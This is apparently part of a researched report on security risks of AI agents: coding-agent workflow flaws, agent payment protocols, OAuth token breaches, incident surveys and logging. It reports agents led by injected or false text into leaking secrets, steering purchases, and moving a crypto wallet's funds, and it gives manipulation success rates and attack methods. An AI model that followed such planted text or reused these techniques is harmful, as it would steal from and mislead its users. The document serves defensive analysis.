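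In all three results, according to Witts, the product marks something as safe at one stage, and a later component relies on that mark to do something more powerful than the original check allowed for. The Codex workflow is the simplest example. Its first stage could do little harm by itself, but it could write to a workspace that the second stage treated as trustworthy.

Some fixes were more thorough than others. Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each new one after Anthropic had patched the last. Each patch blocked one way to reach the secrets but left them on the machine, so it was still worth looking for another. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and made a deeper change, which it announced in April. GitLab's copy of the advisory, *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), warns that the change may disrupt some existing automated workflows.

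Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, is more cautious about Codex, because OpenAI's fix was to restructure its own repository's workflow and document the risk. Another company with a similar multi-stage workflow would have to restructure it too.

These were also demonstrations, although Meged carried them out on repositories that the vendors actually use. Neither Witts nor Underhill reports that criminals exploited the flaws. BeyondTrust, Noma and Novee all sell security products and benefit from alarming findings, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fixed the flaws in their agents, which is good evidence that those flaws were real. As evidence of the GitHub leak, Noma published the workflow run itself.

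Pwn2Own, a contest that pays for previously unknown flaws, added a category for coding agents at its Berlin event this year. Rashidi (2026) reports in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded jailbreaks and any attack that needed an unsafe mode, so contestants had to break the agents in ordinary use.

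### A theft that reached users

At least one attack of this general kind has caused real loss. In February 2026, someone compromised an automated workflow that ran Claude Code for Cline, another AI coding assistant. They stole the token that Cline used to publish its software on npm, a public registry from which programmers install packages, and released a malicious version with an unauthorised agent inside it. It stayed available for about eight hours. (This account comes from trackr.live, which relies on The Hacker News' report of work by a researcher called RyotaK.)

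A publishing token can't read private code or change a repository, but it can still affect a very large number of people because it can be used to send them software. Anyone who installed Cline during those hours could have received the malicious version.

### Does code review contain the risk?

Defenders of coding agents can argue that these risks matter little if a person reads every change before it goes into the product, and this argument has considerable merit. Branch protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so it works the same way whether the agent is working normally, misled or under an attacker's control. If an agent can only propose changes, a maintainer can stop a harmful one by rejecting it. Even a bad merge is fairly easy to reverse if someone notices it before the next release.

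The reply works for harms that need a merge, such as a back door in the main version of a program. Most of the harms in the cases above didn't need one. The Codex token could leak while the agent was setting up its task. Noma's private file became public in a comment, and Meged took credentials from machines that were still processing an issue. In Cline's case, a publishing token let the thief publish a release directly to npm, where the repository's rules on merging don't apply. Rejecting every pull request would not have prevented any of these four harms.

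Human checks on things other than merges can also come too late. Claude Code asks its user whether to trust a repository before working in it. Rashidi describes a since-patched flaw that let a malicious repository extract data, including the user's Anthropic keys, before the user had answered.

Some credentials let an agent get around code review. An agent that uses a developer's own token can approve other people's pull requests in the developer's name, and GitHub will count the approval. An administrator's token may let it skip the rules entirely, because GitHub lets a repository exempt its administrators from them. Giving the agent a separate account prevents it from posing as the developer but creates a smaller problem. When somebody other than the author must approve each change, two people have normally looked at it. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task may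 be able to approve the change, so only one person will have looked at it.

A larger number of pull requests also makes careful review harder. If a maintainer spends 20 minutes on each request, reviewing six a day takes two hours. If agents raise the number to 24, the same care takes eight hours, so the maintainer has to read faster, let requests wait or hand some of the work to software. A customer quoted in GitHub's (2026) announcement of the Agentic Workflows preview said that getting an agent to open a pull request was never the hard part, and that trusting it enough to merge was.

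It is uncertain how much worse review becomes under this pressure. None of the disclosed cases shows this, because the damage happened before a reviewer had anything to approve. Claude Code's users approve most of its permission prompts, but that may not predict how people review pull requests, since a prompt takes a second to answer and a pull request gives the reviewer more to examine. Counting the bugs that reviewers miss wouldn't settle the question either, because an honest mistake often looks like a mistake or fails a test, whereas someone who plants a flaw will try to make it look like ordinary code.

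GitHub's workflows automatically scan every proposed change for threats before another job applies it. The scan doesn't become less thorough as the number of requests grows, so it may catch some of what a hurried reviewer would miss. But it too examines only what the agent proposes to write. If a secret has already left the build machine by another route, the owner has to cancel it and issue a new one, even if nobody merges the pull request.

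## What can a compromised agent do when it can move money?

A maintainer who finds a bad merge can usually undo it. When a compromised agent spends money, the payment method affects whether the owner can get the money back and how much the agent can spend before anyone stops it.

| Form of authority | What limits the loss | Can the owner reverse a payment? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored card | The credit limit or balance, the issuer's fraud checks and any cap the owner has set | Often, by disputing it with the card issuer |
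| Bank or payment-service key | The key's scope, the money in the account and any transfer limits | Sometimes, but a completed bank transfer may need the recipient's cooperation |
| Crypto wallet | The balance, unless the wallet's software enforces a lower limit | Only if the recipient sends the money back |
| One-purchase authorisation | The amount, merchant and expiry time attached to it | Usually, through a refund or a card dispute |

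An agent can use a card, key or wallet again and again, so a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total:

largest loss = the smaller of (money available) and (limit per payment × number of payments before someone stops them)

An agent limited to $100 per payment can still lose $20,000 overnight by making 200 payments. The owner can also authorise only a single purchase or limit total spending, but the software has to enforce a total limit carefully. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the payments company ChainIT, points out that two simultaneous requests can read the same balance and together exceed the limit.

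### How a signed mandate works

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed documents that record what a user has approved. A checkout mandate goes to the merchant, and a payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a purchase with the user present roughly as follows:

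1. The agent and the merchant put together a cart. The merchant lists its contents in a checkout document and signs it.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls.
3. The screen shows the purchase to the user, who approves it, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as the company behind the user's digital wallet. The provider checks the mandate and issues a payment token.
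5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the current cart. The merchant's payment processor checks that the payment belongs to the same checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

A hash ties the user's approval to the contents of the cart. A hash function H turns a document of any length into a short string, and in practice nobody can find two documents that produce the same string. If C is the merchant's signed checkout, both mandates contain H(C). If someone changes the price after the user has approved it, the hash of the altered checkout, H(C′), won't match H(C). For the same reason, a thief can't attach the payment mandate to another cart.

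AP2 also lets an agent buy something while the user is away, such as a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. The user signs "open" mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and set conditions such as a budget. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs the final mandates itself, and the merchant and credential provider check them against the user's conditions. Someone who compromises the agent can therefore choose any purchase that meets those conditions.

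### What each protocol proves to a merchant

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe use a simpler arrangement in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. According to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a buyer saves a card in ChatGPT, and OpenAI sends the card details to the merchant's payment provider with an "allowance". The provider returns a single-use token, which OpenAI forwards to the merchant to complete the purchase. The allowance sets a maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry time, but has no field for the goods being bought.

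Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, also covers an earlier stage, when an agent is still browsing a merchant's website. The agent signs its web requests with a private key. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, describes how Cloudflare, which screens traffic for websites, checks the signature for a merchant. Cloudflare looks up the agent's public key in a directory of registered agents, confirms that the signature hasn't expired, and rejects it if it reuses a recent one-time number. A tag in the request tells the merchant whether the agent is browsing or paying.

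| Protocol | What a successful check shows the merchant | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user approved this checkout, or set conditions that it meets | Why the agent chose these goods |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | The token permits one charge, up to a set amount, for this checkout | Whether the goods are what the user asked for |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A registered agent sent this request recently, and nobody has altered it | Whether an outsider is steering the agent |

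Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* presents an agent's signature as a way to tell legitimate agents from malicious bots. The signature should work well against an impostor without a registered key, but a legitimate agent that has read a prompt injection still has its key, and its signature is still valid. Visa also says that a merchant can verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". This permission is general, so a user who grants it hasn't necessarily agreed to each action the agent takes.

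### A valid mandate for the wrong purchase

Suppose a user asks for running shoes, and a shop has two suitable pairs, at $80 and $120. The shop's description falsely implies that the cheaper pair is no longer available, so the agent puts the $120 pair in the cart. The merchant signs a checkout for $120, the user approves it, and every hash matches. The agent was misled before there was anything to sign, and each document accurately describes the purchase of the $120 pair, so AP2's checks all pass.

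A user who is present can still refuse the purchase, but the screen shows the cart, not the cheaper pair that the agent rejected. *Whispers of Wealth* (January 2026) identified this weakness in AP2, which gives strong guarantees about what the agent executes but doesn't constrain how it decides. The paper's experiment consisted of only ten trials of one shopping task.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 relies on the conditions in the mandates to limit the worst-case loss.

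### Tests of AP2 and of shopping agents

The most detailed test is from September. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) ran version 0.2.0 of AP2's published sample code with fictional users and a malicious merchant who controlled only the text of product listings. They tried three kinds of manipulation, using either the small Gemini models that the sample agents specify or their successor.

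| What the merchant's text tried to do | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent look up another user's payment methods | 90% | 50 |
| Make the agent alter the cart | 56% | 50 |
| Steer the agent to a costlier product with a false claim | 73.3% | 90 |

The researchers improved their wording over three rounds against an undefended system, and the first two rates come from the last round. In the first round, the rates were 32% and 14%. The final figures are a reasonable estimate of what a persistent attacker could achieve, but too high for a merchant's first attempt. The lookup exposed only a label for the other user's card, not a card number a thief could use, and a credential provider could prevent the leak by checking that the account belongs to the logged-in user. Google accepted the leak as a bug of moderate severity.

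The false claim is harder to defend against because it contains no instruction. Developers train models to ignore orders hidden in product descriptions, but an agent can't ignore the descriptions because it needs them to shop. Across 17 versions of Google's models, the claim succeeded in 23.3% to 73.3% of scenarios. Larger models weren't reliably safer. The claim succeeded 61.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 23.3% against the much cheaper 2.5 Flash-Lite. The rate was 41.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 but only 1.2% for Claude Opus 5, partly because Opus often asked the merchant about availability or suggested a third product. A model can resist such a claim, but a merchant or payment company can't choose which model its customers' agents use.

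These percentages measure which product the agent recommended, not how much money anyone lost. They also don't depend much on AP2. On two unrelated shopping-agent systems, the same kind of claim changed the agent's choice in 30 of 30 and 29 of 30 trials, and a listing without the claim never changed it.

Louck and colleagues also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant retrieved the claim from a web page, it followed the claim in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording. This is worrying because agents normally get product information from web pages. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only 8 to 12 trials.

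### How much do spending conditions help?

The researchers then applied AP2's own conditions to the payments that manipulated agents had produced. A list of permitted payees rejected all 634 payments redirected to an attacker. A price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices, which were $401.35 for an item listed at $349, but let through all 597 carts in which the merchant had added an item without changing the total. These uniform results are unsurprising because the conditions are simple comparisons. An owner wants simple comparisons here because a persuasive product description can't change whether $401.35 is more than $349.

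The conditions only work if someone sets them. AP2's sample agent for absent users sets them, but its sample agent for users who are present leaves them empty, presumably because the user will see the cart.

None of this catches the $120 shoes. Checks that compared the signed cart with the shop's listing rejected none of 68 steered purchases, because the agent had bought a real product at its displayed price. Louck and colleagues therefore propose asking the user to confirm whenever the agent picks something more expensive than the cheapest match. This rule was bound to flag all 68, and did, because the attack always promoted a more expensive item. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product in which the user hadn't stated a budget. It didn't interrupt the eight with a budget, because a stated budget counts as permission to spend that much. A user who allows $150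 for shoes would therefore apparently get no warning about the $120 pair.

An attacker may also be able to influence the conditions. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent asked to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its terms that the purchase may need authorisation for up to $80. A second agent should object, but a careless update has loosened its rules. The user sees the higher ceiling explained as "headroom", approves it, and later pays $80. Several things have to go wrong for this to happen, including the user's inattention, but every signature is valid. The proposed fix is for the trusted surface to reject any ceiling above the user's stated limit, without consulting a language model.

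That example is one of five demonstrations by Aviv and colleagues. Together, the five cover all eight of the threats they rate as high-risk, out of 48 catalogued. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own test system. Their work shows what can happen in a system of that design, but not how often it happens.

*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 vulnerabilities in AP2's sample code that don't depend on persuading an agent, such as a flaw in how the code redeems payment tokens. The researchers confirmed one on a running merchant server, which answered an unauthenticated client, and demonstrated the rest by analysing the code. Programmers can fix most of them with ordinary code changes, but three are gaps in the specification itself, so a developer who follows it faithfully will reproduce them.

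### Two agents that lost money

In May 2026, someone took 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. A trading service called Bankr had created the wallet automatically. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that no one at xAI, which makes Grok, administered the wallet, and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely.

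The attacker first widened the agent's permissions in an unusual way, by sending the wallet a digital membership token that unlocked Bankr's tools for making transfers. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* recounts that the attacker then asked Grok to translate a coded message and pass it on to Bankr's bot. The decoded text was an instruction to transfer the tokens, and the bot carried it out. Grok only had to translate and relay the message, because Bankr's bot accepted a post from Grok's account as an order from the wallet's owner. Anyone who could influence Grok's posts could therefore potentially move the wallet's funds.

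Bankr says about 80% of the money came back. A group representing DRB holders disputes Bankr's account and says the attacker offered to return funds only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. The recovery depended on the recipient's willingness to return the money, since no bank could cancel the transfer. TodayOnChain reports that Bankr has since disabled actions triggered by replies on X and introduced optional restrictions on API keys and network addresses.

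The other loss probably came from a break-in to a dashboard, though it is often described as a case of a tricked AI. In March 2025, AIXBT, a bot that comments on cryptocurrency markets, sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* notes that the bot's account posted about having been "baited" and wrongly gave the total as 30 ether. The bot's developer said that an intruder had got into a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies there, and that nobody had manipulated the agent.

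According to the developer, the AIXBT hack was closer to a stolen credential than a prompt injection. The developer had an interest in defending the product but also had access to the system's records, whereas a language model's post about its own failure may be invented. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions security upgrades and new keys afterwards, but no recovery.

Both losses were in cryptocurrency, so they are weak evidence of how often agents lose money through cards and bank accounts. Blockchain transfers are public, so outsiders can see a theft within minutes. A bank that refunds a customer whose shopping agent went wrong has no reason to announce it.

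### Who bears the loss?

Under US and EU payment law, liability depends first on whether the customer authorised the payment. The bank or card issuer normally has to refund most of an unauthorised payment. If the customer did authorise it, the payment normally stands, and the customer has to seek any remedy from the seller.

In the United States, Regulation Z limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Regulation E, which covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, sets the limit at $50 if the customer reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss, and $500 if they take longer. A customer who waits more than 60 days to report unauthorised transfers shown on a statement can lose whatever the thief takes after that.

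Both rules have exceptions that matter for agents. Under Regulation Z, a use isn't unauthorised if the person who made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Under Regulation E, a transfer isn't unauthorised if the customer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person could no longer use it. Regulators were thinking of people, such as a relative who borrows a card and spends too much. How far the same reasoning applies to software is unsettled.

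The EU's second Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer consented to it. The payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone used a lost or stolen card or code, and all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A provider's record that somebody used the customer's card or code doesn't necessarily prove that the customer consented.

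Who pays may therefore depend on how the agent was compromised. If a thief copies a card number from an agent and uses it elsewhere, the customer has a strong claim that the payment was unauthorised, although an EU bank might argue that giving the number to an agent was grossly negligent. The buyer of the $120 shoes has a weak claim because they approved that exact cart, and would do better to return the shoes or complain that the description was false.

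A prompt injection that makes an agent pay a stranger falls between these. The bank can argue that the customer gave the agent access and must accept how the agent uses it. The customer can reply that permission to buy groceries isn't consent to pay a thief. The customer's argument seems stronger under the EU rule, which depends on consent to the payment, than under Regulation E's exception, which depends on who handed over the means of making it.

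Signed mandates would give the user and the merchant better evidence in a dispute. If a payment broke the user's conditions, the mandate would help the user show that they never agreed to it. If the payment met the conditions, the merchant could produce the user's signature, and the user would have to explain why it shouldn't count. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies how to verify this evidence but leaves resolving disputes to others.

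When a customer disputes a card payment, the merchant often pays for the refund. OpenAI leaves refunds and chargebacks (card payments that an issuer reverses) to the merchant and its payment provider. An honest merchant may then lose the sale because a third party misled an agent that the merchant could not inspect.

Companies have less protection than consumers. Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts, and the EU directive lets providers and business customers agree to different terms on liability. For wire transfers, US state laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally leave the loss with the company if the bank acted in good faith and followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on. If that procedure consists of checking a key, and the company gave the key to its purchasing agent, the bank may be able to show that it followed the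 procedure.

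## How far does a breach spread when agents hold keys to other services?

A company that gives its own purchasing agent a key at least knows who has it, but many agents get their access through another company. An agent that schedules meetings, updates sales records and files bug reports needs connections to a calendar, a sales database and GitHub, each with its own login and request format. A developer can build these connections or pay an intermediary that maintains them. Companies that sell finished AI products, such as website chatbots, often connect to their customers' accounts themselves.

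The company that connects an agent to other services collects credentials. Each time a user approves a connection, the company receives an OAuth token and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new token when the first one expires. It has to store both because the agent may need to work while the user is asleep.

A website that checks passwords can keep only a hash of each one, which a thief can't use to log in, but a company that presents tokens to other services has to store the tokens in a usable form. Encrypting them helps if someone steals a disk, but helps less if someone gets into the running system, where the software must be able to decrypt them.

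A company with 1,000 customers who each connect four services holds at least 4,000 tokens, and an intruder who copies them can enter 4,000 accounts on other services. The intruder doesn't need a password or a code from a customer's phone, because the customer already supplied those when approving the connection.

### Salesloft Drift

The best-known precedent is the 2025 breach of Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers, and many linked it to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support requests. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to its GitHub account from March to June, then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services. CyberScoop reported in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder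 got into the GitHub account or the AWS environment, or why the tokens were in the latter.

The thief used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts between August 8 and 18. Larsen, Lin and colleagues concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the thief mainly wanted to find more credentials. The thief searched the exported records for passwords, AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Credentials found this way can spread the breach further, to services that were never connected to Drift.

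Cloudflare (2025), one of the victims, published a timeline of the breach. The thief entered its Salesforce account on August 12, explored it over several days, and on August 17 copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft announced a security issue and revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until August 23, six days after the theft. It then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers may have pasted into support requests. Cloudflare replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse.

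Estimates of the number of victims differ depending on whether they include potential victims or only confirmed ones. Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", its analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025). Some of the organisations Google counted may have lost nothing, and other victims may have kept quiet or not known they were affected. Elastic, a software company, wasn't notified but investigated anyway and found that the breach had exposed one of its email accounts.

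Salesloft could cancel the OAuth tokens itself. It first revoked those for Salesforce. After Google found that the thief had also taken tokens for email accounts, Salesloft replaced the central keys behind all of Drift's OAuth connections. It couldn't cancel the API keys that customers had created at other services and entered into Drift, so customers had to cancel those at the services that issued them. Salesloft also took Drift offline from September 5 to September 16.

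### Vercel and Context.ai

Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, suffered a breach in April 2026 through a product it hadn't bought. Context.ai had released an "AI Office Suite" whose agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access. Context.ai has an interest in pointing this out, but the information is still useful to administrators.

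Trend Micro traces the intrusion to a malware infection at Context.ai around February. The intruder stole OAuth tokens from Context.ai and used one to take over a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account, which led to the employee's Vercel account. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder then moved through internal systems and read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a double supply-chain attack because the intruder reached Vercel through Context.ai, and then Vercel's customers through Vercel.

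Vercel describes the stolen variables as "non-sensitive", meaning that customers had not marked them as sensitive, a setting that stops anyone from reading a variable's value back later. These variables could still contain secrets, and Vercel told customers to treat any API keys, database credentials and signing keys among them as exposed.

The number of victims is unclear. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" of customers and later a small number of additional accounts. It also warned that the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. According to Arcade, which sells a competing way to connect agents, someone offered the Vercel data for sale at $2 million, but an asking price is weak evidence of how much was taken.

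Context.ai noticed an intruder in March, hired investigators, told one customer and shut down the affected systems. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down its servers wouldn't by itself have cancelled those tokens, because Google decides whether to accept them.

Vercel's customers had a similar problem. Deleting a project from Vercel doesn't change the password of the database the project used, so they had to replace each exposed secret at its source. Vercel declared the incident closed on October 16, almost six months after announcing it.

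### Composio

Developers pay Composio to connect their agents to other services. On May 21, 2026, the company disclosed that an intruder had got into its internal systems. Composio (2026) lists 5,001 leaked connections to GitHub, 12 to Gmail and a few to other services, some of them its own test accounts. One of the GitHub tokens was internal and gave access to the code of Composio's product.

A further 5,241 API keys, which let customers use Composio itself, were in a temporary store that the intruder "likely had access to". Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, adds the two figures to get "10,242 doors" and writes that the attackers took all of them, but Composio has confirmed only the loss of the connections, not of the keys. The total also mixes two kinds of credential. A GitHub token opens one user's account, but a developer's Composio key may give access to accounts that many users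 have connected.

The leak could have been much larger. Composio says the leaked connections were about 0.3% of its active total. The list adds up to 5,042 leaked connections, which implies that Composio held around 1.7 million active connections.

Composio hasn't explained in its bulletin how the intruder was first detected. It advised customers to check their GitHub activity over about eight hours on May 21. On the morning of May 23, almost two days after that period ended, it announced that it was revoking the API keys that might have been stolen. That night it began deleting all keys created before 11 p.m. on May 22, including those with no sign of theft, which broke products whose developers hadn't yet switched to new keys.

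Cancelling the connections was harder. Composio revoked all its users' GitHub tokens and whatever tokens it could for about 100 other services. It also asked more than 50 providers to look for exposed credentials on their side. Composio estimates that the connections it can't revoke make up less than 5% of the total, which could still mean tens of thousands. For example, Google may refuse a request to revoke a token from an app that no longer exists, even though the token still works. Composio also can't cancel most API keys entered by its customers' users, who have to do it themselves.

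Many of those users may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent customers. Mintlify, which makes documentation software, replaced credentials for the connections in its Slack agent. According to Hatz AI's *Composio Tool Deprecation*, the company was first told it was unaffected, then late on May 23 read Composio's advice that everyone should reset all their connections. Hatz AI switched off its Composio integrations. Someone who connects GitHub to an agent may therefore depend on a company they didn't choose, both to keep the token safe and to warn them if it leaks.

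Other companies hold customers' keys in a similar way. Braintrust, which holds its customers' keys for AI models, also disclosed a break-in that May, according to SecurityWeek.

### Did anyone have to mislead a model?

In the Drift and Vercel breaches, thieves stole tokens and used them directly, so they had no need to manipulate a model.

The intruder in the Composio breach didn't have to mislead any customer's agent, but Composio says they first got in through "an internal agentic tool" that monitored its systems and reported failed connections. From there, they gained control of automated systems that repair those connections, and eventually ran their own code where Composio runs its tools. Composio hasn't said whether the intruder misled a model inside the first tool or exploited an ordinary software flaw. Kapoor names a different starting point, an employee's stolen Gmail token. Composio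 says the intruder used employees' Gmail tokens to sign in to some secondary systems, which send login links by email, but it doesn't present this as the first step.

Agents probably make this kind of breach larger, though the three cases don't show by how much. An assistant is more useful when it can act in several applications, so people have a reason to connect more services and grant wider permissions. The Vercel employee's "Allow All" is an example. The thefts themselves were arguably ordinary token thefts that had little to do with AI. Drift's tokens would have been just as useful to a thief if a simple script had been answering visitors' questions.

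### How common are incidents involving agents?

Three well-documented breaches are too few to show how common such incidents are. Several surveys try to estimate this, and the most widely quoted figure comes from Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing APIs and agents. It reports that 88% of firms had experienced or suspected a security or privacy incident related to AI agents in the previous twelve months. According to Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms*, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives and heads of engineering in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, all at organisations with at least 250 employees.

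Other surveys give lower figures. Teleport (2026), which sells identity and access controls, commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders, also in December. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports a survey funded by Zenity, an AI security vendor. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) published results from another survey five days later. In June, VentureBeat surveyed 107 people from organisations of more than 100 people.

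| Survey | Share reporting an incident | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | 88% | Confirmed and suspected incidents |
| Cloud Security Alliance, April 21 | 65% | Incidents related to agents |
| Teleport | 59% | Confirmed and strongly suspected incidents with any AI in infrastructure |
| VentureBeat | 54% | Incidents and near-misses |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Zenity, April 16 | 47% | Security incidents involving an agent |

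The same organisation published figures of 65% and 47% within a week, so the answer depends a good deal on whom a survey asks and how. It also depends on whether the survey counts suspected incidents. In Teleport's survey, 35% of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 24% only suspected one (Pitts, 2026, *2026 Research*). Companies often can't tell whether an agent caused a change, so a suspected incident may be real or may be an ordinary fault that someone blamed on the AI. If Gravitee's respondents were anything like Teleport's, far fewer than 88% had a confirmed incident.

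These figures don't measure how serious the incidents were. A privacy incident could be the theft of a customer database or an agent showing one employee another's calendar. VentureBeat also acknowledges that its respondents chose to take part and aren't a probability sample. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

Gravitee's claim that 1.5 million agents are "at risk of going rogue" is weaker still. It starts from an estimate of 3 million agents in large American and British companies. According to an article on longform.social, Gravitee got this estimate by multiplying the average number of agents per surveyed company, 36.9, by about 85,000 companies. It then counted 47% of them as at risk, because respondents said nobody actively monitors or secures that share of their agents. Unmonitored agents are a reasonable worry, but the survey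 didn't find that any had gone rogue or were about to.

Many large companies have probably had some kind of trouble with an agent, but the surveys don't support the claim that nearly nine in ten have suffered a breach.

### Does excess access cause more incidents?

Teleport's survey also found that 76% of organisations that gave AI systems more access than they needed reported at least one confirmed or suspected incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what each task required. The survey is the source of a claim that over-privileged AI leads to 4.5 times as many incidents, but these percentages don't show how many incidents each group had.

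The size of each group matters, and the published percentages give a rough idea of it. Suppose every organisation belongs to one group or the other, and let *p* be the share with over-privileged AI. The overall rate of 59% is then an average of the two:

0.76*p* + 0.17(1 − *p*) = 0.59, so *p* ≈ 0.71

That makes about 146 organisations with over-privileged AI and 59 without. Only about 10 of the 59 reported an incident, so the 17% is based on very few cases. If the sample were random, the true ratio would probably lie between about 2.5 and 8. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, but 4.5 is only a rough estimate of its size.

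A bigger problem is that the two groups may differ in other ways. A company that uses AI for a hundred jobs has more opportunities for an incident than one that uses it for two, and it is also more likely to have granted too much access somewhere. Another of Teleport's findings suggests a similar effect. Organisations that were confident in their AI deployments had an incident rate of 72%, compared with 33% for the rest. Pitts's explanation is that confident organisations are more likely to have deployed complex systems, though confidence may also lead to some carelessness. Differences in complexity could also account for part of the 4.5 figure.

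The incident may also have influenced the answer about access. Someone whose AI system has just deleted a database will probably decide that it had too many permissions, while someone with an identical system and no accident may never have thought about it. Incidents could also have the opposite effect, if companies tighten access afterward and then describe themselves as careful. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* notes that Teleport's definition of AI in infrastructure includes communication between machines and automated compliance work, so the result isn't specifically about agents.

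Pitts nevertheless writes that least privilege "can reduce" incident rates by up to 4.5 times, but a single survey can't establish that. Better evidence would come from companies that narrowed their agents' permissions, kept using the agents for the same work, and recorded incidents before and after the change.

Even that comparison could miss much of the benefit, because a company counts as having had an incident whether a thief read one calendar or every customer's secrets. If the Vercel employee had given Context.ai's agents access to only a single calendar, the intruder could still have stolen the token, and Vercel might still have reported an incident in a survey. But the intruder couldn't have used that token to reach the rest of the employee's Google account.

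## Why does a compromised agent look like a healthy one?

An owner can cancel a stolen key or switch off a hijacked agent only after noticing that something is wrong. Investigators usually look in a log, the record that a service or an agent keeps of each action. They need to know which agent acted and whether it was acting for its owner.

Confirming an agent's identity doesn't show whether it is doing what it should. A purchasing agent that follows instructions hidden in a supplier's email is still the purchasing agent, running on its usual server with its usual key. The two questions are easy to confuse because an ordinary intruder's identity answers both. If a stranger logs in with a guessed password, finding out who it was also settles whether they should have been there.

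In security engineering, attribution means establishing which agent acted and on whose authority. Even perfect attribution doesn't reveal a hijacking, because a hijacked agent uses its owner's authority to serve someone else.

### What a service records

For each call, a service typically records the time, the account behind the credential, the operation, the source network address and whether the call succeeded. SC Media gives the example of an agent that handles expense claims with a single unchanging key. The log may show only that "agent-service-account called expenses-api". A better log would name the agent, the person it was working for, the exact operation and the record it touched.

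The short entry doesn't show which agent made the call. A valid bearer token proves only that the caller had a copy, and several agents may have copies. The longer entry fixes this if each agent has its own credential, but it doesn't show whether the agent was acting for its owner. If a prompt injection makes the agent look up a colleague's bank details while it processes Maria's claim, the log will correctly name the agent, Maria and the record, but it won't include the text that misled the model, because the service never receives it.

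A request's network address sometimes helps reveal a compromise. If a thief copies a key and uses it from another country, the address will look out of place. The address is less useful when the owner's agents run on a cloud service whose addresses keep changing, and it doesn't help against a prompt injection, because the request comes from the agent's usual machine.

### Ten agents with one key

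Suppose a company has ten agents that share one GitHub key. One writes code and opens about 50 pull requests a day. Another handles invoices and has never opened a pull request. Then the invoice agent reads a malicious invoice and opens a pull request.

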